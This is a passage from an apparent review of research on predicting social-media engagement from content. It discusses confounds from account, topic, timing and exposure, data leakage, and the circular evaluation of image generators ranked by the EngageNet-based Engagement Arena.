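A second test by Cheng and colleagues avoids the problem of crude features by comparing identical photos, in 983 groups uploaded by different users and pages. Within a group, a few copies typically collected most of the reshares. Given ten copies and their early reshares, a model picked the most successful one 49.7% of the time. Any predictor that uses only the photo must give all ten copies the same score, so it would be right 10% of the time. Luck doesn't explain all of the difference between copies, since they had different posters and upload times. The largest cascade was twice as likely to come from the first fifth of the uploads as from the last fifth.

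*SMTPD* (Xu et al., 2025), which followed over 282,000 YouTube posts for 30 days, found that early reactions are still important for predicting popularity. A generated draft has no early reactions, so accuracy figures that depend on them don't apply to it.

### Watching is easier to predict than clicking

The number of views depends on how many people find a video, while the share watched depends on what they do after finding it. Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2018), in *Beyond Views*, studied the share watched for 5.3 million YouTube videos mentioned on Twitter. The two can differ widely. A cooking channel in their data averaged 159,508 views per video, but viewers watched only 18% of each, whereas the audience of a much smaller political channel usually watched more than 80%.

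Wu, Rizoiu and Xie predicted the average share of a YouTube video that viewers watched, using only information from before it had any views, with an $R^2$ of 0.77. Much of this comes from length, because people are less likely to finish a long video, and length alone explained over 58% of the variation. They therefore also ranked each video against others of similar length, and predicted this ranking with an $R^2$ of 0.45. The channel's record alone gave 0.42, topic labels 0.19, and basic facts such as category and language 0.04. Even the topic labels may not measure only content, since YouTube uses signals from viewers to assign them.

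Their length-adjusted measure was also steady. For 92.7% of the videos, it changed by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 between day 7 and day 30. This is partly because the day-30 figure is an average that includes the first week, but daily figures were also fairly steady, even for videos whose views came in sudden bursts.

A channel's record can also be misleading. One radio channel released a series of three-hour videos about the US presidential election. Viewers watched the six in the training data for between three and ten minutes, but watched the two in the test data for an hour and a half on average. Those two discussed conspiracy theories and listed them in the title. A model can detect this sort of difference only from the content.

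In *Delving Deep into Engagement Prediction of Short Videos*, Li, Li and colleagues left out the creator's record. They collected 90,000 Snapchat videos, each with more than 2,000 views, and first tested two existing models that predict how people would rate a video's quality. Among videos of similar length, the predicted ratings had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.31 with average watch time. This doesn't directly test human ratings, because the ratings came from models, but it shows that a standard quality score is a poor substitute for engagement.

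They then trained models on engagement itself. To compare videos of different lengths, they divided each video's average watch time by a value close to that of the most-watched videos of the same length, and capped the result at 1. For a 40-second video this value is about 28 seconds, so an average watch time of 14 seconds scores 0.5. After retraining, one of the two quality models reached a rank correlation of 0.635 with this measure. The researchers' own model reached 0.625 with basic visual features, and 0.696 after they added sound, titles, descriptions, automatic captions and aesthetic features. The visuals evidently contained much information about engagement that the quality ratings did not capture.

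Watching may be so much more predictable than retweeting because each viewer of a short video decides more or less independently whether to keep watching, and an average over 2,000 such decisions contains little noise. If 40% of viewers stay past the first five seconds, chance alone typically shifts the observed figure by about one percentage point. Each retweet, by contrast, shows the item to more people, so the effect of early luck can grow. Li, Li and colleagues point out that their measures still depend on the platform's recommendation system, which chooses who sees a video.

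### Recent results for prediction before posting

Several groups published strong results in 2025, but they predicted different things from different information. *VQualA 2025 Challenge on Engagement Prediction for Short Videos* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used an enlarged version of the Snapchat dataset. The Social Media Prediction (SMP) Challenge, another competition, covers whole posts and lets entrants use account information. *MVP* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its winning video entry, and *HyperFusion* (2025), by the same team, describes the third-placed image entry. Kayal, Mettes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors*, gave a general language model written descriptions of YouTube videos.

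| Work | What it predicts | Allowed inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and colleagues (winning entry) | Share of viewers who watch for at least five seconds | Opening frames, audio, title and description | Rank correlation 0.707 |
| *HyperFusion* | Popularity of an image post | Image, text, account, posting time and location | Rank correlation 0.732 |
| *MVP* | Logarithm of views per day | Video, text, tags, posting time, follower count and past popularity of the account | Average error 17.5% |
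| Kayal and colleagues | Global or local hit, among trending videos | Frame descriptions, captions, title, description and labelled examples | 82% correct, or 85.5% with help from a trained network |

The Snapchat result is the most relevant to generated content, because entrants had to make predictions without the creator's history or any reactions. Content alone still predicted this kind of engagement fairly well. The winners combined several open models that process video and text, and fine-tuned them on the competition data. This raised the rank correlation to 0.707, from 0.657 for a baseline built on the earlier Snapchat model. An entry that used only the visuals reached 0.677, and one that used only text, including a description of the music, reached 0.439.

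The SMP results look similar but depend on other information. In *MVP*, removing the account features raised the average error from 17.5% to 30.1%, while removing the video itself raised it only to 18.2%. The small rise somewhat understates the value of the content, because tags and captions also describe what is in the video. The errors are percentages of a logarithmic score, so they are larger than they sound. For a video with 512 views a day, an error of 17.5% means a prediction of about 150 or about 1,700. In *HyperFusion*, by contrast, removing the image lowered the correlation more than removing any other group of features, from 0.732 to 0.692. That team also trained on the model's own confident predictions for the test posts, which someone scoring a single new draft could not do.

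The 82% accuracy in Kayal and colleagues' study comes from an easier task. All the videos had already made YouTube's trending lists, and the researchers compared only those in the top quarter for both views and number of countries with those in the bottom quarter for both. Leaving out the middle raised accuracy from 79.5% to 92.6% when Cheng and colleagues compared only the top and bottom quarters of their photos. The language model in Kayal and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also came out after the videos, so it may have learned about some of the global hits in training. Chatbots did much worse on the close contests between Upworthy headlines.

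Newer models may well improve on these figures with the same videos, because the models in the Snapchat competition were small and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old. But they can't predict from content which of ten identical photos will spread.

### When averages are enough

A developer comparing two generators needs only their averages, and luck matters less in an average. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues, whose model had an $R^2$ of 0.34 for single tweets but 0.98 for average outcomes. With an $R^2$ of 0.34, the unexplained part of a single result has a standard deviation 0.81 times that of popularity. For the average of 1,000 independent results, it is 0.026 times.

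Even if popularity can only be weakly predicted from content, a predictor can still be useful for choosing between drafts. If it has an $R^2$ of 0.05 among the drafts for a post, choosing the higher-scoring of two raises expected popularity by about 0.13 standard deviations. Nobody would notice that gain in one post, but it might matter to an advertiser with thousands of ads.

The figure of 0.98 is less reassuring for comparing generators, because Bakshy and colleagues' model relied mostly on each user's past success. Two generators that post from the same account share that history, so a predictor can distinguish them only by their content, which added almost nothing to the model. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias towards one generator's style.

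It also takes more items to average out luck when a few hits collect most of the engagement, as they did in Music Lab, because one lucky success can move the average. An advertiser that runs thousands of small ads can expect most of the luck to even out, unlike a record label with ten releases a year.

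## How topic, account, timing and dataset effects enter the score

Imagine a dataset in which 80% of the variation in likes lies between accounts and the other 20% between posts from the same account. A crude predictor could ignore the posts and give each one its account's average. Its correlation with real likes would be

$$r = \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$$

which would look excellent in a table of results. But any two versions of a post from one account get the same score, so the predictor can only guess which will do better. Another predictor might order each account's posts perfectly but have no information about the accounts. Its correlation would be only $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. If both parts of the variation are independent and normally distributed, the two compare as follows:

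| Predictor | Correlation with likes | Correct on random pairs | Correct on pairs from one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account averages only | 0.89 | 85% | 50% |
| Differences within accounts only | 0.45 | 65% | 100% |

Anyone choosing between drafts needs the predictor with the lower correlation. The arithmetic is the same if the 80% lies between topics rather than accounts.

### One link, two tweets

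Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, found much the same contrast on Twitter. They trained a classifier on the 10,000 most retweeted and 10,000 least retweeted tweets in a large collection, along with each author's follower count and the posting time. It told the two groups apart 98.8% of the time. They then tested it on pairs of tweets by the same author that linked to the same web page in different words. It picked the more retweeted version only about 55% of the time.

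Part of the gap arises because extremes are easy to separate. The follower count did not cause the gap, since retraining without it brought no improvement. The words still carried information about the subject and the audience. The most heavily weighted words included "bieber", "teen", "fans" and "houston", which are little help to an author who has already decided what to link to.

When Tan and colleagues trained on the pairs instead, accuracy rose to about 66%, compared with 61% for the average person in a separate test. This classifier gave higher scores to versions with words such as "retweet", "please", "breaking" and "official". The more successful version also tended to be longer and more informative, and to sound more like a newspaper headline.

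Even in these pairs, followers who have seen the first tweet may ignore the second. Tan and colleagues checked for this using 632,000 pairs with identical wording, where any difference in retweets had to come from something else. The retweet counts of the two copies correlated at 0.85 for authors with more than 5,000 followers who tweeted again within 12 hours, and at 0.31 for the remaining pairs. The researchers therefore kept only pairs that met both conditions. They also required a clear difference in wording and in retweets, which left 11,404 of 1.77 million pairs. The 66% therefore applies to large accounts and pairs with a clear gap in retweets, and pairs with a smaller gap would probably be harder to predict.

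### Popular subjects

People like pictures of kittens, so a model trained on titles will learn that "kittens" is a good word to use in a title. To separate the effect of the title from that of the picture, *What's in a name?* (Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) used images that people had posted repeatedly on Reddit, where communities of users vote posts up or down. The dataset contains 132,307 submissions of 16,736 images. One image, of a bear riding Abraham Lincoln, was submitted 25 times. Four of those submissions had titles that were variations on "'Merica!", and only one of the four succeeded.

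The researchers divided each submission's score by the average for its community and time of day. Titles alone then explained 14% of the variation, on average across their tests. A model that used the image's own record, the community and the earlier submissions explained 56% without titles and 64% with them. Titles added 8 percentage points once the model accounted for the image and its history, so some of the 14% was probably due to the images.

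Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested their model by posting to Reddit. They posted each of 85 images twice at about the same time, once with a title the model rated highly and once with a title it rated poorly. The posts with highly rated titles received a total score of 10,959, against 3,438 for the others. This is encouraging, but the two versions went to different communities, and two of the posts with highly rated titles reached Reddit's front page and may account for much of that group's total.

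Holding the account constant does not remove the effect of subject. Ding and colleagues used pairs of Instagram pictures from the same user, and the pictures their model scored highest were still often of beautiful people. Good selfies and spectacular scenery came next, and empty backgrounds came last. A generator could raise its score on this model by adding an attractive person to every picture.

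### Posting times and authors

Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2017), in *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock*, matched Reddit images by community and time. In aww, a community for cute animals, posts from around 6 a.m. averaged a score of about 64, and posts from around 7 a.m. about 93. Dividing each score by the average for its hour corrects for this difference only roughly. One extremely popular post raises the average and so lowers the adjusted score of every other post from that hour, and small communities have too few posts for a stable average.

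The researchers therefore compared posts submitted close together, 15 seconds apart on average in the two busiest communities. In each pair, the more popular post had at least twice the other's score and a lead of at least 20. A network given only the posting times did no better than chance on these pairs, so the matching had removed timing as a useful cue.

They did not match on author. In the general picture community, at least 75% of posts came from people who had deleted their accounts or posted only once, and matching would have excluded them all. Instead, they measured how well the author's earlier activity and success predicted the winner. They also tested the content model on 1,000 later pairs from each community. The percentages show how often each method picked the winner:

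| Community | Picture and title | Author's record | Picture and title, later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| aww (cute animals) | 67.1% | 56.3% | 65.5% |
| pics (general) | 62.7% | 55.3% | 66.0% |
| cats | 65.9% | 54.6% | 67.3% |
| MakeupAddiction | 67.7% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| FoodPorn (food) | 65.8% | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| RedditLaqueristas (nail polish) | 66.4% | 68.4% | 65.4% |

Content predicted popularity better than the author's record in every community Hessel and colleagues studied except the nail polish one. There, a good record could mean that people recognised the author or that the author was skilled, and they could not tell which. They expect the author's identity to matter more on Instagram, where people follow accounts instead of topics.

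The content model's scores correlated with the raw Reddit scores at only 0.25 to 0.37. As with the second predictor in the imagined dataset, a developer who looked only at correlations might have rejected a model that was quite good at comparing posts.

Subject still influenced the scores. In one test on aww, the ten highest-scoring images were all of dogs. Signs of a golden retriever were associated with higher scores and signs of a tabby cat with lower ones. Titles containing "saved" or "cancer" also tended to score higher, while those containing "sleepy" or "nap" tended to score lower. The model had learned some of what this community likes, but much of that would not help someone whose subject is already fixed.

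Ding and colleagues did not control for the hour of posting, which they treated as a minor source of wrong labels. To support this, they flipped 30% of their training labels at random, and accuracy fell only from 76.65% to 73.1%. But the real errors may not be random. If people tend to post selfies in the evening, when more followers are online, the wrong labels would consistently favour selfies.

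### Who gets to see a post

A post can collect likes only from people who see it, and a platform's ranking system largely decides how many do. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrend*, treat popularity as the product of attractiveness and exposure. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log(1 + y) = \alpha + \phi$$

Here $y$ is the engagement a post receives, $\alpha$ the attractiveness of its content and $\phi$ its exposure. Exposure is estimated from the posting time, the author's activity, topical trends and how similar earlier posts performed. If this separated attractiveness from exposure, $\alpha$ would be the right score for a generated draft.

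Engagement counts alone don't show how much of a post's popularity comes from its content and how much from its exposure. Ranking systems often show people more of what others have already reacted to, so attractive content gains exposure. If accounts with large audiences also take better photographs, a model could attribute their higher engagement to either factor. *OmniTrend* probably mixes the two partly because its content score is trained to fit a post's total popularity and uses text that includes the author's biography and location. A measure of exposure, such as the number of times the platform showed the post, would help more than a better model, but outside researchers rarely have one.

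### Memes from the first weeks of the pandemic

The events of the collection period can also shape a predictor. For *Dank or Not?* (2020), Barnes, Riesenmy and colleagues collected 129,326 memes posted on Reddit between 17 and 23 March 2020, when governments around the world were introducing coronavirus restrictions. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it had a 68% chance of scoring a random popular meme above a random unpopular one. Guessing would give 50%.

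Words for the virus appeared in 23% of the popular memes and 17% of the others. Since 5% of all memes counted as popular, about 6.6% of the memes with such words were popular, compared with 4.7% of the rest. These words had little influence on the model's predictions, which depended more on features such as text length, image size and the amount of grey. Barnes and colleagues conclude that pandemic content had little effect on success. But the audience was living through the pandemic on all seven days, so their data cannot show how the same jokes would have done in another year.

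The researchers also removed that week's posts whose images no longer loaded, along with GIFs and other formats, which left 80,362 memes. If people delete posts that flop, a dataset built this way contains too few failures. Deliberately excluding unpopular posts has a similar effect. Hessel and colleagues dropped posts with a score below two, and Ding and colleagues dropped pictures with fewer than 50 likes. These rules reduce noise, partly because a post with no likes may be one that nobody saw. But they leave a predictor with few examples of outright failures, which a weak generator may produce often.

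The definition of popularity also affects the score. Barnes and colleagues divided upvotes by the number of subscribers to the community and labelled the top 5% as popular. The largest community had about 10 million subscribers and the smallest fewer than 1,000, so one upvote in the smallest counted for more than 10,000 upvotes in the largest. A model could therefore do well on these labels by recognising which memes came from small communities. The effect was probably limited here, since adding the subscriber count and three similar facts to the picture and text features raised the AUC by only about 0.02.

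### Other communities, languages and platforms

*Judging a Book by Its Cover* (Weissburg, Kumar and Dhillon, 2022) found that the same words in a title affect popularity differently across Reddit communities. Hessel and colleagues' test on later posts suggests that tastes also change within a community. Accuracy for makeup pictures fell by five points, and the pairs the model got right were on average 11 days closer to the training period than those it got wrong. With only 1,000 pairs this is weak evidence, and accuracy rose in two of the other communities.

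The effect of language is harder to examine because many datasets contain only one language. Xu et al. point out that the widely used Social Media Popularity Dataset (SMPD) contains only English-language Flickr posts, with one popularity measurement for each. Training a predictor on SMPD therefore provides no evidence about what a Portuguese-speaking audience, for example, would like.

Differences between platforms can be large. Khosla and colleagues' Flickr predictor barely did better than chance on Ding and colleagues' Instagram pairs. The Instagram model picked the more popular picture in 58.9% of Reddit pairs and 63.3% of Flickr pairs, far below its accuracy on Instagram. Differences in taste can't explain the whole drop, because a model trained on the Reddit data reached only 60.0% there, and the Flickr predictor reached 62.4% on Flickr. Neither set of pairs held the account constant,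 so no model could have judged them well from the pictures alone.

### Leakage between training and test data

The way researchers divide the dataset can also make a test score too high. Leakage occurs when a model receives information in training that it would not have about a new item. If researchers split posts at random, the training and test sets will share accounts, time periods and sometimes pictures.

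Shared accounts matter more when each one appears more often. *Enhancing Relation Modeling with Social Attributes for Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses a post's author and category as inputs. Its version of SMPD contains 305,595 posts by 38,307 users, or about eight each. If 80% of the posts go into training at random, nearly every account with eight posts will have some there, and the model can learn roughly how well that account does. Another of its datasets has 20,337 posts by 17,302 users, so recognising the account would help much less. Using the author as an input is reasonable for forecasting how a post will do, but not for choosing between drafts.

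Duplicate pictures are common in image datasets. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examined seven popular datasets and found that every one had images that appeared in both its training and test sets. It also found test images in the large collections that developers use to pretrain vision models. Popularity datasets are especially likely to contain duplicates because people repost pictures that did well. Hessel and colleagues searched for near-identical images and tried to discard every copy.

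In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that use an item's early spread to predict how far it will eventually spread. They split the data randomly, then by time, so that all the training data came before the test data. On citations of physics papers, errors were 38% to 151% higher with the split by time, and a different model ranked first. On the other three datasets, the top model stayed the same but the order below it changed.

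Leakage may not explain all of the increase, because the split by time may also have set a harder task. With the random split, the task was to predict how much an item would grow after an initial period that began with its own release. With the split by time, it was to predict how much all active items would grow in the next calendar period. Shared users do not explain the result for physics papers, since user overlap was lower with the random split (7%) than with the split by time (18%). Peng and colleagues accept some overlap because people who are active today will often be active tomorrow.

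The effect of time is usually much smaller in other kinds of data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) studied 2,047 datasets from many fields, including 129 with a time order. Ignoring that order raised the AUC by an average of 0.023 where the data changed over time, and by almost nothing elsewhere. Time may matter more for popularity because fashions change quickly. Splitting the data by time would still leave topic effects in place wherever the same subjects stay popular.

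### Changing the subject instead of improving the work

These effects matter more when a generator can act on them. Take the imagined dataset again, with topics in place of accounts, and measure popularity in overall standard deviations. Topic averages then have a standard deviation of 0.89, and posts on the same topic vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.45. Moving from an average topic to one that is a standard deviation more popular raises the expected score by 0.89. Suppose instead that the generator stays on the topic and the developer picks the best of 100 drafts, using a predictor whose correlation with popularity within the topic is 0.3. The expected gain is

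$$0.3 \times 2.508 \times 0.45 \approx 0.34$$

Changing the subject therefore raises the score more than twice as much as choosing from a hundred drafts. Training on the score will favour such changes unless something keeps the generator on topic.

A meme's topic can also affect how people rate it. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, Wu, Weber and Müller (2025) collected captions about work, food or sports for well-known meme images. The captions came from people working alone, people working with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o alone. A separate group of 98 people then rated 150 memes from each source. Memes about work received higher ratings for humour, creativity and how likely people were to share them.

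The memes by GPT-4o alone had the highest average ratings overall, but the differences between the three groups were statistically significant only for memes about work. The study may have been too small to detect differences for food and sports. Each group had 50 memes on each topic, so the AI's lead did not come from picking a better subject, but a test with more prompts about work could have shown a larger lead. The ratings came from paid participants, who did not have to share anything.

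A developer can check how much of a generator's lead comes from its choice of subjects. Let $p_k$ be the share of a generator's output on topic $k$ and $\bar{S}_k$ its average score on that topic. The difference between generators B and A is then

$$\bar{S}^B - \bar{S}^A = \sum_k (p_k^B - p_k^A)\,\bar{S}_k^A + \sum_k p_k^B\,(\bar{S}_k^B - \bar{S}_k^A)$$

The first sum is the effect of choosing different topics, and the second is the difference in scores on the same topics. Suppose A's memes about work average 6 points, its memes about sports average 4, and it writes equal numbers of each, so its overall average is 5. B's memes score 0.3 points lower on both topics, but 90% of them are about work, so B averages 5.5. B's choice of topics raises its average by 0.8 points relative to A's, and its weaker jokes lower it by 0.3.

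Whether B should score higher depends on the task. For someone who runs a general humour page, choosing a subject that people enjoy is part of the job. The extra 0.8 points would be a real advantage there if the subject itself attracts the audience. If memes about work did well in the training data only because large accounts posted them, a small account would gain nothing by switching to that subject. A charity that needs a post about clean water can't use a generator that scores well by writing about office life. The fair comparison for that task is between posts about clean water for the same account, much as Jiang and colleagues compared texts for the same ad.

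Even when the subject can be chosen freely, it can lose appeal as an account repeats it. In one of Ding and colleagues' pairs, 67% of the participants expected a picture of food to get more likes than a picture of a house, but the house got more. The account had posted so much food that its followers may have grown tired of it. A predictor that scores one picture at a time cannot allow for this and would keep giving food high scores.

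## Benchmarks that rank generators by predicted popularity

The Engagement Arena, by Khurana and colleagues, ranks image generators by how popular a model called EngageNet predicts their images will be. Every generator works from the same prompts, so none can rank higher by choosing a more popular subject. Khurana and colleagues trained EngageNet on company tweets because companies post to get reactions. Their full collection, EngagingImageNet, covers 168 million tweets from 10,135 accounts between 2007 and January 2023.

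EngageNet was trained on a much smaller part of the data. Khurana and colleagues kept tweets with images from the last five years, left out news and sports accounts, and took at most 2,000 tweets from each of the 592 remaining accounts. They divided each account's tweets by likes into a low group (the bottom 60%), a medium group (the next 30%) and a high group (the top 10%). A tweet also needed more than 20 likes to enter the low group, more than 30 for the medium group and more than 40 for the high group. The final set had 837,532 images, with an average of 2,435 likes in the high group and 132 in the low group.

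EngageNet is a fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads both images and text. It receives a picture together with the company's name, the posting date, a description of the picture and details such as its size and main colours. From these it predicts the picture's likes on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to the account's other posts. Training minimises

$$L = L_{CE} + 0.1\,L_{MSE}$$

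The first term treats the answer as text, so when the real value is 80, it can penalise a prediction of 79 as much as a prediction of 12. The second term is the squared difference between the predicted and real values. Adding it raised the correlation with real likes from 0.58 to 0.62.

To stop attractive but irrelevant pictures from scoring well, Khurana and colleagues also paired a quarter of the tweets in the medium and high groups with pictures from other tweets and gave each false pair a score between 5 and 15. This barely changed the correlation, but it affects how EngageNet scores generated pictures that don't fit their description.

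### What the correlation of 0.62 measures

Khurana and colleagues set aside about 2,000 images from each group for testing. On these, the predictors they compared had the following correlations with real likes:

| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| EngageNet | 0.62 |
| EngageNet without the date | 0.54 |
| EngageNet without the company | 0.52 |
| EngageNet without either | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V with three solved examples | 0.15 |
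| Five common scores for generated images | 0.03 to 0.07 |

The five common scores include an aesthetic score, a measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, and PickScore, which was trained on people's choices between generated pictures. They did about as well as a version of EngageNet trained on random numbers instead of likes, which scored 0.06. None of the five uses the company or the date, so the fairest comparison is with EngageNet's score of 0.45, which is still far higher.

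The correlation of 0.62 means that EngageNet explains 39% of the variation in likes, compared with 20% without the company and the date. The company matters so much, even though likes are already relative to the account, partly because audiences differ. Khurana and colleagues found that Gucci's followers respond to close attention to the product and Airbnb's to natural light and greenery, and a predictor should use such differences.

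Other reasons have nothing to do with the picture. If a small account has few tweets with more than 20 likes, those will mostly be its most successful ones, so nearly all its images in the dataset have high scores and the company's name is enough to predict them. An account that grew quickly will have most of its popular tweets in the later years, so the company and the date together also help predict the score.

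Some of the 0.62 may also come from leakage between the training and test sets. The dataset has more than two images per tweet on average, and Khurana and colleagues gave every image in a tweet the same number of likes. They chose the test images at random and don't report keeping images from the same tweet together. If they didn't keep them together, EngageNet could often have trained on an image from the same tweet as a test image, with the same company, date and score.

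They also report no separate results for new companies or later periods. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), which predicts likes for tweets in a similar way, reports both. Its model put tweets into the right one of three popularity groups 62.2% of the time on a random test set, 57.9% for unseen brands and 59.2% for an unseen period, compared with 33.3% for guessing. If EngageNet behaves similarly, a stricter test would lower its accuracy only modestly.

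EngageNet can also adapt to another platform. After further training on 15,000 Flickr photographs, its predictions of favourites per view correlated with the real figures at 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the original LLaVA model after the same training. EngageNet had evidently learned something about pictures that is not specific to company tweets, though it needed Flickr data to apply it.

### The oracle behind the Engagement Arena

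For the arena, Khurana and colleagues retrained EngageNet on all their data, including the test images, and called the result an oracle. They present its 0.87 correlation with real likes as evidence that it is a good judge, but it was trained on those likes, so the figure mostly measures memorisation. The test images added only about 6,000 to almost a million, which can hardly have made it much better at judging new pictures. The best estimate of its accuracy on unseen tweets is still 0.62.

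In the arena, the oracle scores pictures that different generators made from the same prompt, and the higher score wins. Khurana and colleagues convert the wins into Elo ratings $R$, a system from chess that applies the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has the highest rating at 1,041, followed by SDXL-DPO at 1,039 and Flux.1-dev at 1,024. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is last at 929. At these ratings, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium should beat Stable Diffusion 1.4 66% of the time but beat SDXL-DPO only 50.3% of the time.

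The companies' own pictures have a rating of 1,070, so Stable Diffusion 3 Medium should beat them 46% of the time. This near-even result may not reflect how engaging the pictures are, because the oracle had trained on the real pictures and their likes and can score them from memory, which it cannot do for new pictures. The effect appears in the scores for the generator PixArt-Sigma, which averages 65.8 on prompts from high-liked tweets, against 91.0 for the real pictures, and 46.3 on prompts from low-liked tweets, against 41.2. The 46% therefore depends heavily on how many prompts came from each group.

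Khurana and colleagues also compared the ranking with human opinion. They used three generators with well-separated ratings: Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Sigma (1,002) and DALL·E 2 (946). Each participant saw 60 pairs of pictures, drawn from a pool of 200, and chose the more appealing and engaging picture in each pair. Their choices agreed with EngageNet's ranking 64.4% of the time.

This is some evidence that the arena ranks better generators higher. But Khurana and colleagues do not report the number of participants or test whether a simple aesthetic score would have agreed just as often. DALL·E 2 is two years older than Stable Diffusion 3, and people may simply have noticed its flaws. Khurana and colleagues also justify using an automatic judge with evidence that expert marketers can hardly predict which ads will succeed. If people's opinions are a poor guide to engagement, agreement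 with them is weak evidence that EngageNet predicts engagement.

### Higher scores for prompts from popular tweets

To find out whether training could make a generator more engaging, Khurana and colleagues modified Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several ways. The oracle's average scores depended strongly on where the prompts came from:

| Pictures | Prompts from high-liked tweets | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
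| Real pictures | 91.0 | 74.4 | 41.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 56.1 | 51.7 | 38.8 |
| Fine-tuned on high-liked pictures | 62.0 | 56.1 | 43.1 |
| Trained on EngageNet's score | 58.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 |

The unmodified generator received no information about likes, yet its pictures scored 17 points higher for prompts from popular tweets than for prompts from unpopular ones. The gap between the real pictures was 50 points, so about 35% of it remained when generated pictures replaced all the real ones.

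One possible explanation is context leakage, in which the oracle bases its score on the tweet around the picture. The oracle receives the original company, date and description along with the generated picture, and it was trained on the same tweet with its real like count. It could recognise the tweet and shift the score towards that count.

The prompts may also differ. Khurana and colleagues give two example descriptions of a living room with a couch, a coffee table and a rug. The picture whose description also mentioned large windows got far more likes. A generator that follows that description will draw the windows, which may make its image more attractive. A higher score would then be correct, because it would reflect an effect of the subject.

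A third possibility is that Stable Diffusion followed the prompts from unpopular tweets less faithfully. EngageNet learned to give mismatched pictures very low scores, so these pictures would lose points. But a standard measure of the match between picture and prompt was almost the same for all three groups (33.1, 32.9 and 32.8), so the evidence for this is weak. Khurana and colleagues built the false pairs only from tweets in the medium and high groups, so EngageNet had no examples of a low-liked tweet with the wrong picture. This may explain why generated pictures lose so many more points for prompts from popular tweets.

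The table can't separate leakage from an effect of the subject. Khurana and colleagues don't report scores for a blank picture with each tweet's details, which would show how much the context contributes by itself. They also don't report a test that swaps the dates and companies while keeping the pictures.

Leakage has a limited effect on a ranking of generators because they all receive the same prompts and contexts, and an error they share cannot change their order. It can still make the differences between generators look smaller than they are, because part of every score does not depend on the picture.

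Predicted engagement is harder to interpret as a measure of picture quality when the prompt changes. Khurana and colleagues also tried to improve pictures for low-liked tweets by replacing each description with the most similar one from a high-liked tweet. They report that this raised predicted engagement by 12.4% on average. That average includes real pictures, which gained 37.7%, while the thirteen generators alone gained an average of 10.5%. The new descriptions came from tweets that the oracle, the model predicting engagement, had seen in training with high scores. If the oracle also received the new description as input, the score could have risen without any improvement in the picture.

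The row for real pictures hints at how strongly the context affects the score. These are presumably the high-liked pictures whose descriptions the search found. If so, pictures of a kind that average 91 in their own tweets scored 56.8 when the oracle judged them as part of a low-liked tweet. Some of the drop may have occurred because the pictures did not fit their new tweets.

### Circular evaluation

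A generator trained on a score tends to do well on it whether or not its output has improved. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which covers search systems judged by language models, calls this circularity and defines it as a leak of the evaluation signal into the system under test. It can happen by accident when a developer uses a judge's data or rules of thumb. The paper proposes checking for circularity by ranking the same systems using human judgments and seeing which ones change places.

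The Engagement Arena is open to this problem. One version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on EngageNet's score, and the arena's judge, the oracle, is the same kind of model as EngageNet with less than 1% more training data, so it is likely to share EngageNet's consistent mistakes. Even so, this version gained only 3% to 4%, while fine-tuning on high-liked pictures gained 9% to 11%.

The fine-tuned version is not independent of the oracle either, because it learned to imitate the same high-liked pictures that the oracle had learned to score near the top. Its aesthetic score fell from about 5.2 to 4.8. The oracle's score can't show whether the pictures became more like successful company posts in ways that followers enjoy or picked up only the look of a company post.

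Fine-tuning the generator SDXL at a reduced picture size raised its score from 35.1 to 48.3 on prompts from tweets with few likes. Most of this gain probably just made up for the drop caused by the smaller size, since the ordinary SDXL scored 49.1 on the same kind of prompts without fine-tuning.

The choice of judge can even reverse a result. Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Optimized Image Generation*, an earlier version of this work, used a different reward. They trained a language model to describe the colours, objects and layout of a picture for a given level of likes. They then rewarded a generated picture according to how probable its own description was under that model, with the level set to high. With this design reward as the judge, fine-tuning on high-liked pictures made Stable Diffusion worse. With the later oracle, it was the most successful kind of training:

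| Version of Stable Diffusion | Design reward (prompts from high-liked / low-liked tweets) | Oracle (prompts from high-liked / low-liked tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 242.5 / 238.5 | 56.1 / 38.8 |
| Fine-tuned on high-liked pictures | 239.0 / 223.6 | 62.0 / 43.1 |
| Trained on the design reward | 254.9 / 247.6 | 57.9 / 39.5 |

The generator trained on the design reward ranked first only when the design reward was the judge. The two columns come from different samples of tweets, so the generators may not be exactly the same. Unless the difference in samples explains the reversal, at least one of the two judges must be wrong about fine-tuning.

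Another weakness of the design reward is that it can favour a picture just for containing more objects. It adds up the probabilities of all the words and symbols in the picture's description, and each contributes a positive amount, so the longer description of a picture with more objects can earn a higher reward. Khurana and colleagues chose this sum over other formulas because it gave better scores for aesthetics and realism, but they did not compare the formulas on real likes.

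Other fields have tried to avoid circularity by using different judges for training and final evaluation. *MedAD-R1* (2026), a system that explains abnormalities in medical images, was trained with a reward from one medical model. A panel of three models from other families then tested how consistent its reasoning was. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) separated the judges less strictly, because its reward model learned from one Claude model's labels and a later Claude model did the final scoring. In a check on 100 examples, the reward model agreed with human annotators 91% of the time.

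An independent judge is harder to find for popularity, because predictors trained on the same likes tend to share biases. A more independent judge would need reactions from other accounts or another platform, and a fully independent one would be a real audience.

### HotComment and imitation of past hits

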